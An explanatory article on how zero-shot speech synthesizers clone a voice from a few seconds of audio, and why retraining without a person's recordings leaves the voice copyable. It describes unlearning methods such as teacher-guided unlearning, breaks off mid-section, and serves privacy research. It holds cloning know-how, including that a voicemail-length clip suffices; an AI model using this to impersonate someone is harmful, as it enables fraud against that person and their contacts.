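# Why deleting a speaker's training data does not stop zero-shot voice cloning

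## How does a speech synthesizer copy a voice it has never heard?

Zero-shot text-to-speech imitates the voice in a short recording, which the user supplies along with the text to speak. "Zero-shot" means that the model does no training on that speaker. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change, and the recording alone determines whose voice comes out. This recording, called the reference clip or audio prompt, often lasts about three seconds. Teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta built several of the best-known systems between 2018 and 2023. People who have lost their voices to illness or surgery could use such a system to speak as they once did. Anyone can also use it to fake another person's speech, so researchers have begun to look for ways to make a trained model stop copying a particular person.

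A user uploads three seconds of a stranger's speech and types a sentence. Software turns the sentence into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It turns the clip into either a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, or a string of codes from an audio compressor. A neural network takes both inputs and produces a new spectrogram or string of codes for the typed sentence. A final component converts this into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. The process doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing of the stranger afterwards.

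Older multi-speaker synthesizers could not take a clip of a new voice as input. *Deep Voice 2* (Arık, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) gave each training speaker a small vector of numbers, which started as random values and was adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. The speakers shared nearly all the other weights, so one system could learn hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of speech each. The vectors formed a table, and the user chose a voice by choosing its row. A speaker outside the training data had no row, and only further training could add one. A year later, a Google team compared a lookup table of this kind with its own design and listed the table's scores for speakers outside the training data as "N/A".

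### Two ways in for the clip

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described the Google design in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. They replaced the table with a speaker encoder, a second network that computes a vector from any audio it receives. This vector, called a speaker embedding, is a list of 256 numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. They trained the encoder only to tell speakers apart, using 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people. Training made the embeddings of one person's utterances more similar to each other and less similar to those of other people. They then froze the encoder and trained a synthesizer that received the embedding at every time step. The encoder can also compute an embedding from a clip of someone who was not in its training data.

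The copies were recognisable but rough. On a set of clean recordings of mostly British voices, listeners rated how similar the copies sounded to the real speakers on a five-point scale. The copies scored 3.28 for unseen speakers (people absent from the synthesizer's training data) and 4.22 for seen ones. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. In another test, Jia and colleagues gave the synthesizer ten random points in place of real embeddings. It produced natural-sounding speech in ten voices that did not closely match anyone in the training data. So an embedding works as a position in a space of possible voices, and the synthesizer can produce speech from positions that match no training speaker.

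StyleTTS2, a later model that some of the unlearning experiments use, also compresses the clip. Its style encoder turns audio into a vector, and a diffusion model, a network that makes data by removing noise in steps, learns to produce vectors that match the encoder's output (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026, *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*). The speech decoder uses the result to generate speech.

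Jia and colleagues acknowledged that compressing a voice into a short vector leaves little use for extra audio. The alternative is to give the network the whole clip as context. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that does this. An audio compressor cuts the clip into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. VALL-E then treats speech much as a language model treats text. Given the phonemes and the clip's codes, one network predicts the first code of each new frame in turn, and a second network predicts the other seven.

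The first network is trained without a marked boundary between prompt and continuation, so every opening stretch of a recording serves as the prompt for whatever follows it. To clone a voice, the user supplies a clip as the opening stretch and the network continues it, often keeping the clip's emotion and room echo as well as the voice. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes this arrangement, with a language model between two compressors, as typical of systems built on audio codes.

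Meta's Voicebox also uses the clip as context, but it generates speech by filling in a gap, whereas VALL-E continues a sequence. F5-TTS, a later model, also works by infilling.

### Voicebox, step by step

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) trained an English model on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later used the same design for the main unlearning experiments.

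Training starts from a recording and its transcript. The recording is converted to a mel-spectrogram, which has 100 frames a second and 80 numbers per frame. Each number measures the energy in one frequency band, and the bands are spaced to roughly match human hearing. A speech recogniser aligns the transcript with the audio and labels each frame with the phoneme being spoken, so a vowel that lasts 70 milliseconds spans seven frames. The training program then blanks out a stretch of the spectrogram. It removes the whole spectrogram in three cases out of ten, and between 70 and 100 per cent of it in the rest. The network receives the phoneme labels for every frame and the audio for the remaining frames, and has to fill in the missing audio.

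Nobody says a sentence the same way twice, so a network that predicts a single spectrogram for it tends to blur the possible versions together. Voicebox instead uses flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity field. At any point on the way from random noise to speech, it predicts which direction to move and how fast.

Let $x$ be the true spectrogram and $x_0$ an array of random noise of the same size. Flow matching connects the two with a straight path. At time $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, the point on the path is

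$$x_t = (1-(1-\sigma_{\min})t)\,x_0 + t\,x,$$

and the velocity along the path is

$$u_t(x_t \mid x) = x - (1-\sigma_{\min})\,x_0.$$

The constant $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny, typically 0.00001. For practical purposes $x_t$ slides from pure noise to pure speech, and the velocity is speech minus noise. In training the program knows both ends of the path and can compute the velocity directly. The network receives only the mixture $x_t$, the time and the surrounding information, and training reduces the error in its prediction:

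$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,m,\,(x,z),\,x_0}\left\| m \odot \big(u_t(x_t \mid x) - v_t(x_t, x_{ctx}, z; \theta)\big)\right\|^2$$

- $v_t$ is the velocity that the network predicts, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
- $m$ is the mask, with 1 on every blanked frame and 0 elsewhere. The sign $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so errors on frames whose audio the network already has count for nothing.
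- $x_{ctx}$ is the context: the spectrogram with zeros in the blanked frames, or $(1-m)\odot x$.
- $z$ is the transcript as a sequence of phoneme labels, one per frame.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random times, masks, recordings and noise.

Kim and colleagues apply the mask only to $u_t$ in their printed loss. This is probably a notation error, because the loss as written would train the network to predict zero velocity wherever the audio is already known.

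To copy a voice, the program treats the clip and the new sentence as one recording with its second part missing. Suppose the clip lasts three seconds and the sentence should last four. The spectrogram then has 700 frames, of which 300 hold the clip and 400 are blank. A smaller network has already chosen a length for each new phoneme, guided by the pace of the clip. The clip needs a transcript because its frames, like the blank ones, carry phoneme labels. The blank frames start as noise. The network predicts a velocity, the program moves the frames a short way in that direction, and the network predicts again from the new position. The default is 32 predictions, though Le and colleagues found that fewer than ten could give very good speech. Another network, called a vocoder, then converts the spectrogram to sound.

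There is one refinement, classifier-free guidance, which comes up again in the unlearning experiments. In a fifth of training cases Le and colleagues withheld both the transcript and the context, so the same network can also predict a velocity for speech in general. During generation the program combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{v}_t = (1+\alpha)\,v_t(\text{with clip and text}) - \alpha\,v_t(\text{with neither}).$$

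A larger $\alpha$ moves the output further from generic speech and closer to the requested sentence in the target voice. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

### Putting numbers on a copy

Speaker similarity, or SIM, compares two recordings through their speaker embeddings. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings, SIM is their cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_b\|},$$

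which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have no direction in common. Wang, Le and Kim and their colleagues all used an embedding network named WavLM-TDCNN. The network matters, since another one would put the same pair of recordings elsewhere on the scale.

Kim and colleagues measured SIM on real speech from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, using 100 random pairs of clips from the same speaker and 100 from different speakers. Same-speaker pairs had a mean SIM of 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. Voicebox, working from three-second clips, scored 0.662, so by this measure its copies resemble the speaker about as much as a second real recording would. Le and colleagues report a higher score for real recordings in their own test, 0.754, and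 the copies fall somewhat short of that. The two teams probably paired their recordings differently, and a difference of a few hundredths between papers should not carry much weight.

Word error rate (WER) measures whether speech is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and WER is the percentage of words it gets wrong against the text the user typed. In Le and colleagues' test, real recordings scored 2.2 per cent, VALL-E 5.9 and Voicebox 1.9. Recognisers struggle with expressive or noisy speech, so Voicebox's score does not mean it speaks better than people do. Le and colleagues also warn that a lower WER need not mean better quality.

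### Why filling gaps teaches imitation

Voicebox's training data has no speaker labels. The network receives some audio around a gap and the words that belong in the gap, and it learns to fill in the missing speech. The next example may come from a different reader with a different microphone. An average voice would be wrong nearly every time. Memorising one reader would help only with that reader's recordings, and audiobook collections of this size contain around 7,000 readers. The network lowers its error across all of them by learning to infer the voice from the surrounding audio and use it to fill the gap. This procedure isn't specific to any person, so it also works on someone who was never in the data.

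An experiment by Le and colleagues supports this. They trained smaller versions of the model on nested subsets of data, with the number of speakers growing roughly in proportion to the hours of speech, and tested how well each version cloned a voice from a clip.

| Training data (hours) | WER (%) | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.30 | 0.151 |
| 600 | 2.11 | 0.417 |
| 6,000 | 2.08 | 0.573 |
| 60,000 | 2.05 | 0.645 |

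The SIM column compares the output with a version of the clip that has been passed through the vocoder, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those for real recordings. Sixty hours of training data were enough for clear speech, but the voice matched the clip little better than a different person's would. The match improved as the training data grew, but hours and speakers increased together, so their effects cannot be separated. Jia and colleagues had found earlier that increasing the number of speakers used to train their encoder from about 1,200 to 18,000 raised listeners' similarity ratings from 2.23 to 3.03. This suggests that the number of speakers matters, although the encoder trained on more speakers also had a bigger network and different recordings.

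The loss function also affects how closely the output matches the speaker's voice. In a comparison on 1,000 hours of speech, Le and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.597 when the loss counted errors only inside the gap, and 0.528 when it counted every frame. A network that predicted a single best spectrogram, without flow matching, reached at most 0.520. Word error rate (WER) barely changed in any of these cases.

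Current models still need very little audio. In 2025 Kim and colleagues trained their own version of Voicebox on 50,000 hours of English and tested it on speakers who were not in that data. With three seconds of audio from each speaker, it reached a SIM of 0.649. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that high-fidelity cloning is possible with clips "as short as three seconds". Most voicemail greetings would be long enough. Two seconds may be enough for a passable copy, since the original Voicebox matched VALL-E's similarity with about two thirds of the audio. Longer clips helped at first, and then the gains levelled off.

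### What unlearning means

Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose specific knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The field grew out of privacy requests from people who want their records removed from a model as well as from a database. The strictest method is exact unlearning, which discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on everything except the data to forget. Kim and colleagues describe it as the field's long-standing gold standard, and its advantage is that the new model has never been trained on the deleted records. However, retraining takes a lot of computation. The English Voicebox took 500,000 training updates, and repeating them for every request would be hard to sustain, so much recent research concerns approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. Exact unlearning has a more basic problem with a zero-shot voice model, because it turns a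 seen speaker into an unseen one, and the model can already copy unseen speakers.

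## Why does deleting a person's recordings leave their voice copyable?

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by comparing its result with a model retrained without the unwanted data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give the standard for privacy requests: the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the retrained one. Training has a random element, so strictly the comparison is between the distributions of models that the two procedures produce. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ one person's recordings and $U$ the unlearning method. The method should then satisfy

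$$U\big(A(D),\,D_f\big) \approx A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where $D \setminus D_f$ is the training data without that person's recordings. Exact unlearning carries out the right-hand side, and approximate methods try to end up in the same place more cheaply.

For a zero-shot voice model, the standard leads to the wrong place:

1. An unlearning method succeeds when its result matches a model retrained without the person's recordings.
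2. To the retrained model, that person is an unseen speaker.
3. Zero-shot models copy unseen speakers from a few seconds of audio.
4. So a method that succeeds perfectly produces a model that copies the person.

Approximating the retrained model more closely doesn't help, because the retrained model can itself clone the voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues reject the standard for this reason. The solution is to drop step 1, which is only a definition, and choose a different target.

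By this standard, the original model counts as perfectly unlearned for anyone who was never in its training data, because there is nothing to delete and the two sides of the formula are already equal. Yet when Kim and colleagues gave Voicebox clips of a speaker from outside its training data, the copies had a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.678. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, expect most real opt-out requests to come from people who were not in the training data.

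The argument depends on separating the influence of someone's recordings from the ability to imitate them. Influence is the difference the recordings made, compared with how the model would have turned out without them. Ability is what the model can do with the person's clip, wherever that skill came from. Both can be expressed in SIM. If $S(D)$ is the original model's score on a person's clips and $S_0$ is the typical score for two different people, then

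$$S(D) - S_0 = \underbrace{S(D) - S(D\setminus D_f)}_{\text{influence}} + \underbrace{S(D\setminus D_f) - S_0}_{\text{remaining ability}}.$$

Retraining without the person's recordings removes only the influence term. How much this reduces the model's ability to copy their voice depends on the size of that term relative to the other, which researchers can measure experimentally.

### Ten readers removed from Voicebox

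Kim and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025. They had trained Voicebox on LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of English audiobooks read by some 7,000 people. They picked ten readers at random from the middle half by amount of audio, which ranged from 440 to 4,603 seconds per reader. The ten averaged 20 minutes each and together supplied about 1/15,000 of the audio. Kim and colleagues then trained a new Voicebox from scratch on everyone else's speech, with the same settings. They also tried fine-tuning, which takes less computation, by giving the original model another 145,000 training updates on everyone else's speech. They tested each model by giving it three-second clips of the ten readers and comparing its output with the clips.

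The table gives the SIM scores, along with results from a similar fine-tuning experiment that Lee and colleagues ran on F5-TTS. The last two columns show the same models' scores on LibriSpeech readers, whose recordings were not in the training data.

| Model and treatment | Removed speakers, before | Removed speakers, after | LibriSpeech readers, before | LibriSpeech readers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
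| Voicebox, retrained from scratch | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Voicebox, fine-tuned on the others | 0.708 | 0.675 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| F5-TTS, fine-tuned on the others | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.654 |

After full retraining without the ten readers' recordings, Voicebox still copied their voices with a similarity score of 0.687. Two real recordings of the same person average 0.66, although that figure comes from different readers. The speech also stayed clear, with a word error rate of 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent before retraining.

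Two different people average 0.09, so a method that made the copies sound like strangers would lower the score by about 0.618. Retraining lowered it by 0.021:

$$\frac{0.708 - 0.687}{0.708 - 0.09} = \frac{0.021}{0.618} \approx 3.4\%.$$

Fine-tuning closed about 5 per cent of the gap. The 0.09 floor comes from LibriSpeech and may be slightly off for these ten readers, but even with a floor of 0.17, which is high for two strangers, retraining closes only 4 per cent.

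Even 3 per cent may overstate the influence of the recordings. The retrained model also scored 0.006 lower on the LibriSpeech readers, who were in neither model's training data, so part of the drop probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs. The fine-tuning result also suggests that the figure may be too high. The fine-tuned model scored lower than the retrained one, even though it started from weights that already reflected the ten readers and so should have kept more of their influence. The original model had also probably trained on the recordings that Kim and colleagues later used as test clips, since they seem to have divided up each reader's audio only for the unlearning stage. If so, some of its small advantage could come from having trained on those particular recordings.

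Kim and colleagues retrained only once, so it is unknown how much the 0.021 figure would change in a second run. Their significance test doesn't show this, because it pools all the unlearning methods, including some that changed the model drastically.

Lee and colleagues also tested F5-TTS, a different model trained on a different collection of speech, the multilingual Emilia. They chose ten speakers from the English part of Emilia and fine-tuned the model on the remaining speakers, which took 52 hours on two graphics processors. The score for the ten speakers fell by 0.001, while the score for LibriSpeech readers fell by 0.024, so the training did more harm to copies of people who had made no request. Lee and colleagues did not retrain F5-TTS from scratch, so the Voicebox run is the only direct test of exact unlearning among these experiments.

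If a person's recordings mattered much, models should copy seen speakers clearly better than unseen ones. They don't do so reliably. F5-TTS scored 0.657 on its ten seen speakers and 0.668 on ten unseen ones. When Kim and colleagues trained another Voicebox on LibriTTS, a smaller audiobook collection, it scored 0.503 on seen speakers and 0.610 on unseen ones. The seen speakers' copies also had about twice the word error rate, so their recordings may simply have been harder to work with. Unmodified StyleTTS2 scored 0.88 on seen speakers and between 0.85 and 0.90 on unseen ones in Lertpetchpun and colleagues' tests, which used another embedding network and therefore another scale. These comparisons involve different people in each group, and none of them is as good as removing a speaker and retraining. They do make a large hidden benefit from being in the training data unlikely. (Whether a seen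 speaker is harder to suppress is a separate matter.)

### Why one speaker is dispensable

Voices differ in pitch, the resonances of the throat and mouth, pace and accent. A model needs many examples to learn how these features vary and combine, but it doesn't need any particular person's. Removing one reader out of 7,000 leaves others with a similar pitch or accent.

Jia and colleagues trained one older synthesizer on 98 mostly British speakers and another on about 1,200 mostly American audiobook readers. Listeners then rated on a five-point scale how similar the copied voices were to the real ones. The first synthesizer's copies scored 0.94 lower for speakers missing from its training data than for speakers in it. For the second synthesizer, the difference was 0.25. A person's presence in the training data therefore made much less difference to the synthesizer trained on more speakers,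 although the number of speakers can't explain the whole change because the collections also differed in noise and recording style.

Jia and colleagues also checked the copies with a speaker verifier, a program that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the <!-- -->program is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A lower rate means the copies are easier to match to the correct speaker. For unseen audiobook readers, the rate was 29 per cent with the 98-speaker synthesizer and 5 per cent with the 1,200-speaker one. Real recordings gave just under 1 per cent. Some of this improvement came from training on the same kind of audiobook speech as the test. But the 1,200-speaker synthesizer also did better on unseen British speakers, even though their speech differed from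 its training data. Its error rate was 6.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 98-speaker one.

The speaker encoder also improved with more speakers. When Jia and colleagues increased the number of people from 8,400 to 18,000, listeners' similarity rating rose from 2.54 to 3.03. That is an average of about 0.00005 of a point per added person, far below anything a listening test could detect. The average is rough because the recordings also changed between versions.

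The ability to clone voices depends on the whole set of training speakers, so deleting one person's recordings does not remove it. Deleting many speakers would probably weaken it, since Jia and colleagues got poorer copies of unseen speakers when they trained on far fewer people.

Some people may be harder to replace than the ten readers in the Voicebox experiment. The average reader in LibriHeavy has about seven hours of audio, but three quarters have less than 77 minutes, so a few prolific readers must supply a large share. Kim and colleagues excluded the top quarter. People with unusual voices may also be hard to replace. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder only on North American speech, and the system sometimes gave British speakers the wrong accent. Listeners also rated copies of unseen British speakers lower when the synthesizer was trained on the American audiobooks, 2.77 against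 3.28, even though those copies did better with the verifier. If only one speaker in a training set had a certain accent, removing that person might deprive the model of information that the other speakers could not supply. The published retraining experiment did not include such a case.

Jia and colleagues also noticed that copies of unseen speakers had the right pitch and resonances but lost some nuances, such as a person's characteristic rhythm and intonation. Retraining could conceivably remove a few mannerisms that barely affect SIM, but that would do little for someone whose family still recognises the copied voice on the phone.

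In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that the ability is general. They first applied teacher-guided unlearning, which trains a model to answer a chosen person's clips with random voices, and one reader's SIM fell from 0.721 to 0.164. They then processed a second reader's request without using any recordings of the first, and the first reader's score rose to 0.612, about 80 per cent of the way back. The second round of training included practice at copying retained speakers, which restored the model's ability to copy the first reader, who was not among them. The first reader had been in the original training data, so a leftover trace of that voice may have helped. Either way, further training on other people's speech is a poor way to make a model forget someone, because it also gives the model practice at copying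 voices.

### When the prompt contains what the model forgot

Shumailov and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, which they call "ununlearning", where a user puts the forgotten knowledge back through the prompt. Their example is a model that has lost the concept of a tiger but still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes. A user can define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model that never trained on tigers can use the definition just as well. The developer could also remove cats and stripes, but the model would then do worse on zebras.

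Shumailov and colleagues support this case with reasoning and illustrations, without an experiment. They limit it to content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. A request about a voice involves both, because the motive is privacy, but a person who wants the cloning to stop wants the model to be unable to do it.

Deletion is easier to get around for voices than for text. Someone trying to restore dangerous chemical knowledge has to know enough to describe what is missing, and the model has to infer the rest. A voice-cloning user needs no such expertise, because the reference clip contains the pitch, resonances and accent that the model will copy, and supplying a clip is the normal way to use the system. A developer also can't remove a pitch or accent from the model to protect one speaker without damaging its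 copies of everyone else who shares it.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

A person who asks a company to delete their voice may want it to stop using their recordings, including through a model trained on them, or may want the model to stop speaking in their voice. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call these aims removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on the model's weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of the model's output. They argue that researchers and policymakers often treat the two as interchangeable and so expect unlearning to do things it can't.

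Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as their main example. If a developer removes every copyrighted image of the character and trains a new image model, those images have no effect on its weights. The new model may still generate something that looks like Spiderman, because generative models combine what they have learned into things that were not in the data. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining, which fully removes the influence of specific items in a dataset but doesn't guarantee anything about patterns the model can learn from the rest.

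Voice cloning is an extreme case of this. An image model trained without pictures of Spiderman may or may not produce a good likeness of him, but a zero-shot voice model is built to copy voices that were not in its training data, from a sample the user provides. Retraining the model without a person's recordings therefore removes their data completely but does almost nothing to suppress copies of their voice.

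Bogen and colleagues are also doubtful about suppression. They see no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim such as "no Spiderman" into a task for an algorithm, and they argue that no technical method can account for everything people might do with a model's output. The first objection has less force for voices, because Kim and colleagues could define what the model should do. Given a retained speaker's clip, it should copy that speaker, and given a forget speaker's clip, it should speak in some other voice. Researchers can check both with a similarity score. But there is no sharp line between similar voices, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict the use of the system by others who sound like them. A similarity score doesn't measure how much of that restriction is acceptable.

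### What deletion does achieve

Deletion works as people expect in systems that store their speakers in a fixed table, such as Deep Voice 2. If the developer removes someone's recordings and retrains the model, the new table has no entry for that person, and the user can't supply a clip instead. A user with access to the weights could still add an entry through further training, but this is much more work than selecting an existing speaker. Jia and colleagues describe one later system that added speakers this way with a small amount of audio, and another, VoiceLoop, that needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech for good results.

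If only the speaker's table entry is removed, without retraining, users can no longer select the voice, but the recordings still influence the weights that all the speakers share. Retraining a zero-shot model without the recordings removes that influence, but the model can still copy the voice.

The strongest reason to retrain a zero-shot model without a person's recordings is that it may have memorised them. Generative models mostly learn general patterns, but Bogen and colleagues point out that they also memorise part of their training data almost exactly. A speech model might reproduce a recording, including any phone number or diagnosis mentioned in it. Retraining without the recording prevents this if no duplicate remains in the data. For someone whose private voicemails are in the training set, that could matter more than whether a stranger can clone their voice.

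Retraining also removes evidence that a person was in the data. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular recording or person's speech was in a model's training set. If the collection came from a clinic for people with speech disorders, membership alone would reveal something about a person's health.

The unlearning experiments on Voicebox, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 measure how closely a model copies a voice from a clip and whether the result is clear, but they do not measure either risk. To test for memorisation, researchers could blank out part of a training recording, give Voicebox the surrounding audio and the words, and check whether it restores the missing part more accurately than it does for a new recording by the same person. Running the same test on a model retrained without the recording would show how much of any advantage came from training on it.

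Speaker similarity would be a poor test of whether a model was trained on a person's voice. In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, retraining changed the average score by 0.021, while the original scores of just three readers ranged from 0.674 to 0.866. An outsider who saw a high score couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on that speaker or the voice was simply easy to copy.

Deleting the stored audio also helps, whether or not anyone retrains the model. The company can't use it to train its next system, and a thief can't steal it from the company's servers for use as a reference clip. Someone who wants to clone the voice would have to find a few seconds of it elsewhere.

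## How does teacher-guided unlearning turn one voice into random voices?

Retraining without a person's recordings leaves a model that can still copy them, so Kim and colleagues defined unlearning by how the model responds to a clip. They divide speakers into a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R$, which contains everyone else. Let $\theta^-$ be the unlearned model, $x^s$ a clip of speaker $s$ and $y$ the text to speak. The model should meet two conditions:

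$$\theta^-(x^r, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,\mathrm{spk}=r} \quad (r \in R), \qquad\qquad \theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,\mathrm{spk}\neq f} \quad (f \in F).$$

Here $\hat{x}_y$ is speech that delivers the text $y$, and the superscript gives the voice. Given a retained speaker's clip, the model copies the voice as before. Given a forget speaker's clip, it still speaks the sentence clearly, but in another voice. Silence or noise would also stop the cloning but would not meet the second condition. Neither condition depends on training data, so the definition also covers people whose recordings the model never trained on.

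### Why the replacement voice should vary

Kim and colleagues rule out disguising the person's voice in the same way every time, although this could meet the second condition. Their example is a change of pitch. If the model always raised a forget speaker's pitch by four semitones, a forger could generate a sentence and lower the recording by four semitones in an audio editor to recover the victim's voice. Any reversible fixed change has this weakness, because the output still contains the original voice in altered form.

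The argument is weaker against a fixed substitute. If the model answered every clip of one person in the same unrelated stranger's voice, the output would contain nothing of the original voice to recover. Kim and colleagues worry that any consistent pattern could help someone trace the forget speaker, but they do not demonstrate such an attack. A fixed substitute might also happen to resemble a real person, in which case every attempted forgery would sound like that person. Random voices avoid this problem and are also easy to produce as training examples.

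### Why training in reverse fails

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its error on a recording. The simplest way to unlearn is to adjust them to raise the error on the forget speakers' recordings, a method called negative gradient or gradient ascent. If $\mathcal{L}$ is Voicebox's usual loss, the method minimises $-\mathcal{L}$.

Reversing the loss is a problem because squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum. Suppose the correct velocity for one entry in the spectrogram is 2, and a different but natural voice would need 3. Predicting 3 gives a squared error of 1, while predicting 102 gives 10,000. The reversed loss is therefore far lower for the nonsensical answer, and even lower for 1,002. Training has no natural stopping point, and the loss doesn't guide the model towards another person's voice.

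Another approach uses the original model for comparison. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues tested a loss that keeps the two models' outputs close for retained speakers and drives them apart for forget speakers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\theta(x^r,y^r)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^r,y^r)\big) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\theta(x^f,y^f)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^f,y^f)\big).$$

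The paper uses $\lambda = 0.5$. The retain term gives other speakers some protection, which the negative-gradient method lacked because it trained only on forget speakers. But the subtracted term can grow without limit and eventually outweigh any damage to retained speakers.

Voice and words are also entangled, because the same 80 numbers in each frame encode both the vowel and the speaker's voice. An output can therefore differ from the original because the voice has changed or because it is no longer speech. Kim and colleagues found that the KL-trained model produced something close to noise when given forget speakers' clips, and a speech recogniser got 47 per cent of the words wrong. Because noise doesn't resemble anyone's voice, a similarity score alone would have made this look like a success.

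Tuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, did not fix either method. Kim and colleagues tried several rates and settled on the smallest for both, one ten-thousandth of the peak rate they used for teacher-guided unlearning. Smaller updates slow the damage, but the loss still has no point at which unlearning is complete.

Limiting the push may not be enough either. Lertpetchpun and colleagues added a term to one of their StyleTTS2 methods that moves the output away from forget speakers and stops counting once the output is far enough away. Speech generated from forget speakers' clips still became less clear. They suspect the term pushes the voice vector outside the range of natural voices, where the decoder can't handle it. A safer loss would give the model an example of the speech it should produce.

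### The missing recording

Flow matching requires a target spectrogram. Training Voicebox to produce another voice when given a forget speaker's clip therefore requires a recording of someone else saying the same words with the same timing.

The timing matters because Voicebox receives one phoneme label for each frame, a hundredth of a second, and those labels have to fit both the audio around the gap and the speech that belongs in it. If the forget speaker holds a vowel for seven frames and another reader holds it for nine, the labels from that vowel on no longer match the second reader's audio, and the filled gap won't join up with the speech that follows. Kim and colleagues write in their conference slides that "aligned voice pairs do not naturally exist".

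Their simpler method, sample-guided unlearning (SGU), avoids the problem by letting the second speaker say something else. The program takes a forget speaker's recording $x^f$ and a randomly chosen retained speaker's recording $x^r$ and joins them end to end, along with their phoneme labels $z^f$ and $z^r$. It then blanks out the whole of the retained speaker's part:

$$x = [\,x^f,\; x^r\,], \qquad z = [\,z^f,\; z^r\,], \qquad x_{ctx} = [\,x^f,\; 0\,].$$

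The network receives the forget speaker's audio and the labels for both parts, and the target for the blank part is the retained speaker's real recording. Each example pairs the forget speaker with a new random voice, so the network learns that the forget speaker's audio does not predict the voice that follows.

SGU gives the network less context than ordinary Voicebox training, where a gap can fall in the middle of a recording with audio on both sides. In SGU, the network has audio only from the forget speaker's side. A gap across the join would have a different person's speech on each side, with different tempo and rhythm, and Kim and colleagues expected the model to learn unnatural speech from such examples.

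Kim and colleagues attribute SGU's weaker results to this lost context, and SGU did damage the copying of retained speakers more than teacher-guided unlearning did. However, a normal cloning request also has a clip on one side and a blank on the other, so missing context may not be the whole explanation. Each of SGU's forget examples is a complete recording followed by a completely blank one, the same layout as a cloning request for any speaker, while the retained examples come from single recordings. The network could therefore have partly learned to ignore the clip whenever the input has this layout. Kim and colleagues did not test for this, but it would fit a result from Lee and colleagues, who applied SGU to F5-TTS and got random voices for retained speakers too.

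### Making the target with the original model

Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) uses the original model to create the missing recording. Voicebox can generate speech without an audio clip because in training it sometimes had to fill in a whole recording from phoneme labels alone. Le and colleagues had already shown a use for this, which they called style shuffling. If Voicebox receives the frame-by-frame labels of an existing recording and no audio, it generates the same words with the same timing in a new voice, which depends on the random noise from which generation starts.

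In machine learning, a model whose outputs serve as training targets for another model is called a teacher, and the model in training is the student. TGU works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the original model. Freeze one as the teacher and train the other as the student.
2. Draw a training recording. With a probability of 20 per cent it comes from a forget speaker, and otherwise from a retained speaker.
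3. For a forget speaker's recording $x^f$ with labels $z^f$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$ and let the teacher turn it into speech $\bar{x}$, using the labels but no audio. This takes 32 steps of prediction.
4. Blank out a stretch of $x^f$. Give the student the remaining audio and the labels, and train it to fill the gap with the matching frames of $\bar{x}$.
5. For a retained speaker's recording $x^r$, train as usual, with the speaker's own missing audio as the target.
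6. Update the student's weights and return to step 2.

Because $\bar{x}$ has exactly the same timing as $x^f$, the gap can fall anywhere in the recording, and the student can use audio from both sides of it. This solves the problem that limited SGU. When training ends, the developer deploys the student in place of the original model.

### The losses and settings

For a forget speaker, the path from noise to speech ends at the teacher's recording:

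$$x_t^f = (1-(1-\sigma_{\min})t)\,x_0 + t\,\bar{x},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big(\bar{x} - (1-\sigma_{\min})\,x_0 - v_t(x_t^f,\, x_{ctx}^f,\, z^f;\, \theta^-)\big)\big\|^2.$$

- $\bar{x}$ is the teacher's random-voice speech.
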